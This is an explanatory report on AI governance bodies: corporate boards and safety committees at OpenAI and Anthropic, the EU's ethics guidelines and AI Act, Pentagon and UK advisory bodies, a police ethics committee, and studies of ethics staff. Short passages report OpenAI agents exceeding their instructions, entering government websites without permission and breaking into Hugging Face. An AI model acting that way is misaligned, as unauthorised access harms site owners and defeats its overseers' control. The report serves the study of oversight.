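Fried and Reiter compare the crisis with one at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let a self-appointing group of directors protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Unilever responded by giving the partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors likewise hurt their own cause, since Altman stayed while most of the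 directors and several safety-minded researchers eventually left.

The comparison is useful but rests on two cases, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. It is also unclear how much the board's action caused the later departures. Fried and Reiter name Sutskever and Mira Murati among the safety-minded researchers who left, but both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

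Firing a popular chief executive is also an unusually drastic decision. A body that can't do that might still be able to hold back a product, because few engineers would resign over a month's delay to one model, particularly if the board explained the danger.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first it only made recommendations to the full board, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, and Altman was a member. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI gave it authority to delay releases.

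The power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt releases now has legal backing. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. Under the structure the attorneys general accepted that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board.

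The attorneys general were more successful than the 2023 board because OpenAI needed their approval and its employees couldn't escape them by changing jobs. They can apparently also intervene if the committee fails to do its work. But the committee's members share many interests with the company, because nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried argued that the directors are hardly more constrained than their predecessors.

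The most important documented delay came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without permission.

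*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee. The committee may have been involved privately, or its power to stop a release may have encouraged managers to act first. Political pressure was also intense, since the announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump. The delay shows that OpenAI can hold back an important product for safety reasons, but the public evidence does not show that the committee was responsible.

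### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, instead set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust holds this power through a special share that carries no right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested.

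The trust has five seats, and the serving trustees choose new ones. In October the members were the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the health charity executive Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, although nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been lenient with it.

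The trustees can't directly veto a model. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. They also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

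The trust could elect four of the seven directors, or 57%, but under earlier rules that majority wasn't always enough. Some decisions needed either 61% of the directors or the consent of one director elected by investors. A revised charter in September 2026 dropped that requirement, although a private agreement may still give the investors' director some special powers.

The founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own about 1.7 billion, or roughly 10% of the company, so the special share gives them about five times as many votes as their stake alone would. The special share lapses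 once the group holding it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but stockholders can change the trust's powers. The original terms let a large majority of them do so without the trustees' consent, as the trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority would rise over time as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". They expect it to stop trustees from doing anything investors would strongly oppose, which would also make the trustees less able to protect the public when safety is expensive.

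That argument predates the share filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, public investors have much less influence over the trustees than Fried and Reiter expected, and the people who run the company have more. This might protect Anthropic's mission from shareholders who want faster growth, but it would help much less if the founders were making the mistake.

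The table compares the two companies' arrangements, using Fried and Reiter for OpenAI and the share filing and Mowshowitz for Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest |
| What directors must consider | Only the mission on safety and security; otherwise also investors and other people affected | The mission, investors and other people affected |
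| Direct power to stop a release | Yes, through the Foundation's safety committee | None for the trust, which can replace its directors |
| Controller's financial stake | 26% of the company in late 2025 | None |
| Who can restrain the controller | State attorneys general; other investors can remove a few directors | The founders and employees together |

OpenAI's safety committee is formally stronger than Anthropic's trust, but structure may matter less than who runs the company. In February 2026, Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense, and OpenAI did not visibly do so. An article on LexBlog concludes that the difference lay in the conviction of Anthropic's leaders, because OpenAI had the more elaborate structure. One case can't prove this, and the trust may have helped to choose or reassure those leaders.

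The trust has changed who sits on Anthropic's board, but no public record shows it delaying or stopping a model. The trustees' advice when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development isn't public, and the trust doesn't have to publish anything.

The trust also has not faced a revolt like the one at OpenAI. Anthropic depends on partners that can pressure it without controlling the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Broadcom supplies the company with computing equipment, offers to finance it and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. That should make it less dependent on any one investor for a while, but it will still need many computers.

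### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

A safety committee or an outside evaluator can't judge dangers it isn't told about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the operation.

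OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

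The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

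The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI could have a good reason to restrict what employees tell an evaluator, since details of a security flaw could help attackers. Someone whose job includes talking to METR could still break a reasonable rule. But a company that wanted to punish inconvenient researchers could also call their actions a breach of confidentiality. To decide, an investigator would need the policy, the messages and METR's account of what it received.

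The dismissals may discourage others from speaking even if OpenAI was right about all three. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs, but not exactly what they did wrong, may answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously. The researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had already had this effect. They know the company well but are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

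The question is more pressing because OpenAI had recently promised outside evaluators greater access. The researchers urged it to keep that promise. They addressed their letter of 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A committee with the authority to halt a release should be able to get the policy and the messages, and tell the remaining staff what they may say to METR.

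## What have governments' own AI ethics committees achieved?

Governments, like companies, can ignore the advice of their AI ethics committees, leave the committees without staff or close them. But governments can also turn the advice into law. The European Union did this with much of what its expert group proposed, although one of the group's members had described the group's work as ethics washing.

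### The EU's expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then to recommend policies and investments. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Google, IBM and Airbus. Three more came from lobbying associations, which gave industry half the seats. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten seats went to organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to one of the lobbying associations, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

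The guidelines, which no company had to follow, came out in April 2019 and set seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Klöver and Fanta criticised the process but found the text remarkably concrete. For example, developers were supposed to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it, and people whose lives it strongly affected were supposed to be able to demand an explanation.

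### Metzinger's account from inside

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the group. It asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, to define red lines, things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held several workshops and proposed a list that included researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and using AI systems that operate in disguise.

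According to Metzinger, the industry members then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It treats the four subjects as "critical concerns" and tells developers to weigh ethical principles against one another and document the trade-offs. In slides for a European Parliament event that March, Metzinger (2019) objected that some situations may have no ethically acceptable trade-off.

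Anyone can check that the words are missing, but the claim about who removed them rests on what members told journalists. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC supported Metzinger's account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Haggstrom (2019) also backed Metzinger in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, but he wasn't a neutral witness because the two had worked together on passages that the group left out.

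Academics as well as industry pushed for cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become intelligent enough to act independently of people. The academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. The section shrank to a footnote, which records that many members considered such risks unrealistic. That judgement looks worse now, because in 2026 the UN's scientific panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

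In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. He believed that companies use ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws. He thought that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw the red lines.

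### What reached the AI Act

Within three months, the group itself revived one of the red lines, a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, its second document, proposed the ban in June 2019. ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group had founded, put the ban first in its list of highlights, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, complained that the recommendations prioritised the rapid adoption of AI, but applauded the proposed ban.

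The next Commission did draw some red lines, as Metzinger had hoped. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, now prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse, applies from December 2026. The four proposed red lines have fared differently:

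| Proposed red line | 2019 guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A concern | Banned |
| Identifying people by their faces | A concern | Police may not do it live in public places, with some exceptions |
| AI that operates in disguise | A concern | Legal, but people must generally be told they are dealing with AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | A concern | Not covered, because the Act excludes military uses |

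The seven requirements influenced the Act more directly. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it said it had derived the requirements for "high-risk" systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, mark exams or decide who gets a loan. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency became legal duties for these systems. Fairness and accountability became narrower duties, such as checking data for bias and keeping logs, while environmental well-being stayed mostly voluntary.

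This is better evidence of influence than most advisory bodies can offer, because the decision-maker named its source and outsiders can compare the two texts. But the group probably didn't cause the EU to legislate. IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI* reports that the group warned against "prescriptive regulation". Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking the Commission presidency. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two of the group's ethicists complained in 2020 that the Commission's first plans ignored its own experts. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament were also demanding bans. Most likely, politicians wanted a law and the group's guidelines supplied much of what the law required of high-risk systems.

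The critics have a stronger case when they say that ethics work caused delay. The group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late, and it had not resumed that discussion when the guidelines came out five months later. Klöver and Fanta pointed out that the suspension suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. Five months is a small part of a process that lasted until 2024, though the Commission might have begun drafting a law sooner if it hadn't asked for guidelines first.

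### The 2026 deferral

The requirements that came from the guidelines are also the main part of the Act that the EU has postponed. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as surgical robots from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

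One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company is presumed to comply with the law if it follows an official European standard, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). That standard covers quality management, and the rest are still in development. Companies can reasonably object to a requirement when nobody has specified how to test for it.

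When the Commission proposed the delay, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned that it would harm consumers and that a biased AI model could deny someone a loan (Euronews, 2025). Discrimination law still applies to such a lender, but the AI Act's duties to check the data and provide human oversight won't apply until more than eight and a half years after the group published its guidelines. Raposo (2026) also criticises the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

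The ban on social scoring, a red line that industry members reportedly removed from the guidelines, took effect on its original date. Most of the requirements they accepted have not yet taken effect. Companies could easily accept those requirements in 2019 because they were voluntary. Although Metzinger was right that the guidelines alone would bind nobody, the defenders of ethics committees have the stronger case overall, because a legal duty with a starting date is worth more than a guideline, unless the EU postpones it again.

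### The Pentagon's council

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI that closely followed a proposal from an outside advisory board. It calls the work of putting them into practice "Responsible AI", and since May 2021 its Responsible AI Working Council has been the permanent forum for coordinating that work. The council's members are officials who are supposed to carry out the policy.

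The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. The council now meets again but has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet. GAO therefore warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again", as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports.

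Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight system, struggled to learn what others were doing. These complaints are about poor coordination and don't show that the gap made any weapon less safe.

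GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's tenets of responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten systems may not be typical, since the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, but the three answers about monitoring are still worrying.

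The office that runs the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that had already moved the department's chief AI officer a level further from the Secretary of Defense. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

The department's priorities had also changed by January 2026, when its new strategy called for an "AI first" military force. According to GAO, the strategy also clarified that responsible AI meant using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Even if the council had met often, an office with three employees would have had trouble slowing AI adoption under those conditions.

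GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but GAO's report sets no completion date. The Pentagon has been slow to act on similar advice. After an earlier audit, GAO recommended a timeline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and in August 2024 promised to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. A year later, it had given GAO no further information. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's older recommendations.

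The Pentagon may well produce a charter, since writing one would cost almost nothing. Filling the seven posts takes money and a leader who wants people in them, so the number of staff in a year's time will be better evidence of the Pentagon's intentions than a charter.

### Committees that governments closed

The Pentagon's council lapsed because its managers were busy with other things, but some governments have closed advisory bodies deliberately. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the US homeland security department to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on protecting infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. In April 2024 the department named 22 members, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders and public officials.

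In November 2024 the department published a framework that it had developed with the board. It listed voluntary measures for cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators to keep AI from causing failures. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including those of the famous chief executives on the board.

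The framework is still available, but there is no public evidence that any operator changed its practices because of it. The board had about two months to promote it before closing. The decision to close the board also stopped the department's Cyber Safety Review Board while it was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. That was arguably a greater loss, because the investigation never produced a report, while a later administration can still take up the finished framework.

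Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lasted longer and achieved more. The government founded it in 2018 and planned to make it legally independent, but never did. In November 2020 the centre recommended requiring public bodies to disclose when an algorithm plays a significant part in decisions about people. A year later the government published a standard form for these disclosures, and some public bodies began testing it.

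The government closed the centre's outside advisory board in September 2023 and renamed the remaining staff the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. That same month it announced that all government departments would have to use the disclosure form, which was based on the centre's recommendation. The recommendation probably survived because officials had already turned it into a working form that another part of the government could run.

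Departments were slow to comply. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the requirement began, though the government published a batch of records the next month. Closing the centre may have contributed to the delay by removing outside advisers who could have complained.

Germany's 16-member Data Ethics Commission, which Klöver and Fanta suspected of being a substitute for regulation, delivered its report in October 2019 and then disbanded as planned. The report recommended five levels of regulation for algorithms, from none to a complete ban. The European Commission described this scheme in its February 2020 plans for AI regulation, and the AI Act has four levels of risk. European law already regulated riskier products more strictly, but the German report may have helped to establish this approach for AI.

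### The West Midlands committee

Most ethics committees disclose too little for outsiders to follow how they handle a proposal. The data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham, is an exception because it has published most of its papers and minutes since 2019. The force set up the committee with the region's police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force. Its members have included academics, members of the public, and people from the police and the commissioner's office.

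Most proposals come from the force's Data Analytics Lab, which builds tools such as models that estimate who will reoffend. The lab sends the committee a briefing paper and presents the project at one of its quarterly meetings, with a police officer to explain how the force would use it. After a discussion, the committee can give six kinds of advice:

- approve the project
- approve it with minor changes
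- approve it with major changes
- reject it
- ask for more information
- continue or change course, if the police are already acting on the lab's work

The lab then decides what to do with the advice and often returns to a later meeting. The chief constable makes the final decision on what the police use. The committee has no budget or legal powers of its own.

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the committee. The researchers read the minutes and interviewed ten committee members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten community representatives. One committee member said that "numerous projects" had ceased, and another said that the committee improved almost everything it considered. The study gives only examples, so the share of projects the committee changed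 or stopped is unknown.

The clearest example of a stopped project is a model meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. The police told the committee that the model's predictions were 54% accurate. The committee repeatedly replied that this wasn't good enough, and the police shelved the model partly for that reason. They also found an error in the code, and the true accuracy was much lower. The error might have ended the project anyway, but the committee objected while the police still believed the 54% figure.

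A count of cancelled projects would overstate the committee's influence, because not all of them ended because of the committee. Minutes from July 2020 record that the lab had already discontinued one project, and that the committee gave no advice and simply commended the lab for being willing to stop (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020).

Changes to projects are easier to trace. The committee worried that a model of future offending would be biased if it used data on people whom officers had stopped and searched without finding anything. The lab removed those records, and a police representative said the model was no less accurate without them. Analysts studying knife crime also examined wider social and economic causes after advice from the committee, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2022).

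The police have also turned down requests. In March 2020 a reviewer asked for outside legal advice on a project about modern slavery. The police replied that the force's own lawyers had already advised and that it wasn't clear what a second opinion would add, according to the written exchange published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020).

One police representative complained that the committee had too much influence. Some finished tools sat unused because staff were waiting for permission they didn't need. Formally the committee could only advise, but some employees treated it as if it could block a tool. This probably gave the committee more influence than any of its six kinds of advice, though that influence could disappear as soon as a chief constable told staff to stop waiting.

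Oswald and colleagues also found serious gaps. Projects were often not brought back to the committee once the police were using them, so it couldn't check whether its advice had worked. In July 2021 members complained that they couldn't judge the ethics of a model without knowing how officers would use it. The minutes are not a verbatim record, but they rarely mention particular human rights, and the word "privacy" appears only ten times across 19 meetings.

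The study has a conflict of interest, because Marion Oswald, who led it, had chaired the committee from the start. The criticism in the report suggests that the researchers didn't simply praise the committee, and one member told them that revisions sometimes failed to fix the problems it had raised. Still, someone with no connection to the committee should repeat the study and count the outcomes.

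The latest evidence on the committee, now the Ethics Panel, comes from its own *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. The report describes a chatbot that answers calls to the police's non-emergency number. After panel members raised concerns, the police made the chatbot tell callers that it wasn't a real person and let them switch to a human. The panel also told the developers of an algorithm that predicts serious harm from stalking to come back after more work. According to the report, the panel strengthened its independence that year, but its new members were the chief executive and head of policy, who joined to support its work.

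A committee that reviews projects can still miss ordinary uses of AI. In January 2026 the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had invented a football match that appeared in police intelligence about fans of an Israeli club. The police had used that intelligence to support banning the fans from a game in Birmingham, and Guildford retired within days of the admission. The mistake came from everyday use of a general-purpose chatbot rather than a model the lab had built.

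In June 2024 the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner wanted to make the ethics committee a core function of his office, according to its *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). The British government has since announced that it will abolish police and crime commissioners in May 2028. Whoever takes over the commissioner's work will have to decide whether to keep the committee.

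## What do studies of ethics staff and review boards find?

Few organisations publish minutes as the West Midlands committee does, so researchers studying whether ethics staff and review boards change anything mostly have to ask the people involved. The answers are fairly consistent. Colleagues usually listen politely to ethics staff, but the staff seldom have the authority to delay a product. Reviewers seem to have more effect when the people they review still need something from them, such as money or permission, though there is less evidence for this.

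### What has changed since 2019

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI", the usual corporate name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025.

In the early studies, developers who tested for bias usually did so because one of them cared or because the public had already noticed a problem. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs and set procedures, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

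More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give ethics work lower priority than other AI development. Review boards are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or resources. Staff in several studies feared that their own reviews were turning into box-ticking.

Companies have often written policies and hired people because they expected regulation, but this doesn't guarantee better products. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that companies responded to American anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good conduct even when the companies' practices had not changed.

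Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies cover older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications, so there is least evidence about the companies whose decisions matter most for frontier models. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

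*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI processes. The researchers had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was staff who resisted the work or felt it had little to do with them. The study covers only one organisation, but better templates and checklists would do little to help a company with the same problem.

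### Why ethics staff rely on persuasion

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe this resistance from the perspective of ethics staff. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences in 2022. Their research predates AI companies' present size and speed.

Most of the ethics staff found their colleagues agreeable until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Senior managers set those dates, and product managers controlled the time and money needed for a fairness test or a new dataset. Teams often trained a model and were about to release it before they consulted the ethics staff, so any serious change meant a delay. One former ethics worker said sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

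The companies' performance measures added to the problem. Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on those figures, but ethics staff had no comparable number for harm they had prevented. An intern, called James in the study, worked for a company that made money from users' engagement. He had to look for proof that leaving the platform unchanged would cost the company more than slowing users down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers also asked ethics staff what fairness score counted as a pass, but there was often no agreed answer.

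The staff had no formal authority, so they depended on personal relationships, which reorganisations kept breaking up. One of them, James, had three bosses in three months. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. A third, Dave, found out who had the most influence in a team before presenting his results to it.

These tactics sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on who was on the team. They also put the risk on individuals. Dave started the ethics work at one company, then left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw no protection for anyone who did. An ethics office whose influence depends on one person's friendships can lose that influence when the person resigns.

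A few participants described a better system, in which every product had to be assessed at the start and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones. They mostly liked this system, which resembles how many companies already handle privacy and security.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements. The people who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or those with the worst stories may have stayed silent because of the agreements, so it is hard to say which way the sample is biased. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their own company. Six replies are far too few to generalise from, but they suggest that some ethics staff are even more isolated than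 they think.

### What review boards do

An algorithm review board is a committee that examines an organisation's AI systems before or during their use. Between July and September 2023, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, out of 35 they had contacted, for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). Eight of the interviewees had such a board at their organisation, including all those who worked in health care.

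| Sector | What the board reviewed | Its power | How it measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects according to risk | Advice only | Not specified |
| Technology | Documents | Advice only | Undecided |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before release |
| Health | Documents | Unanimous decision | Undecided |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decided | Tools registered; reviews and their results |
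| Health | Projects whose developers asked | Advice only | Not specified |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | Overdue problems |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | No public failures |

Five of the eight boards, all in health or finance, could stop a system. The three that could not included the only board at a technology company.

Ten of the 17 participants said that successful oversight had to fit into the organisation's existing processes, which was the most common answer. A bank, for example, already employs people to check its financial models. If they also check AI, the bank doesn't have to create a new authority, and its developers are used to waiting for approval. A company with no such process has to create a review board, pay for it and persuade people to use it all at once.

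Six participants named support from leaders, and three of them considered it the most important factor. Executives who cared about the work tended to give it staff, money and attention. The same number named receptive developers and an existing culture of regulation, so leadership's second place was less clear than a summary of the study might suggest.

The most common obstacle, which 13 participants mentioned, was the conflict between responsible AI and profit. Reviews cost money and slow development straight away, while the harm they prevent is invisible. A few people said oversight staff were vulnerable in a downturn. Two participants from finance and health care disagreed, saying their organisations wouldn't compromise even when oversight was expensive, because their reputations depended on the welfare of customers or patients.

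The delays can be long. At one financial firm, approval was almost instant for a low-risk system and took two weeks to a month for a complex one. At one health organisation, approval could take over a year for a tool that worked with electronic health records. An AI company that releases several models a year would find a year's delay very hard to accept.

Hadley and colleagues' interviews don't establish their conclusion that review boards are among the more effective forms of oversight. No participant felt entirely confident in their own measure of success, and counting approvals doesn't show whether the approved systems were any safer. Seven people called a board a promising idea, but their own organisations didn't have one. Health and finance are also heavily regulated, and regulation may be why organisations in those sectors both have boards and behave cautiously.

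### Are written policies matched by monitoring?

Written policies were more common than boards. Thirteen of the 17 people in the same study worked at organisations that had a policy, but only two reported impact assessments or outside audits, and one said training for developers was in preparation. Seven said that continuing to monitor AI already in use was a challenge. Monitoring needs staff for as long as the system runs, whereas a policy needs few resources once it is written.

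Larger surveys point to a similar gap between policy and practice, but they don't measure monitoring. Deng and colleagues summarise a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, which found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that big technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of building a system. Hadley and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than 850 organisations, in which 56% relied on a chief data officer or someone in a similar job as their only means of ensuring responsible AI. Participants in Hadley and colleagues' own study worried that one person in that job would have too much work and too narrow a range of knowledge.

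Neither survey measured how many organisations with a written policy check their systems after release. The best evidence on that comes from individual public bodies, such as the West Midlands committee, which often didn't see a project again once the police were using it. Nobody has shown that most organisations have AI policies but don't monitor their systems, though it may well be true. Researchers could test this by asking each organisation they survey to name one system in use, the person who checks it and the date of the last check.

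### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), which Munn cited as evidence against AI principles, tested whether a code of ethics alone changes decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the rest that its culture was based on the Association for Computing Machinery's code, and showed them a short version of it. Everyone then answered the same 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

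In one dilemma, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data (10%), as did 6 of the 56 who had not seen it (11%). The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

A null result in groups this small doesn't prove that the code had no effect. In another dilemma, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. That gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but a larger study might have found a real difference. The other group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general statement rather than with nothing. It also measured what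 people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a deadline is near.

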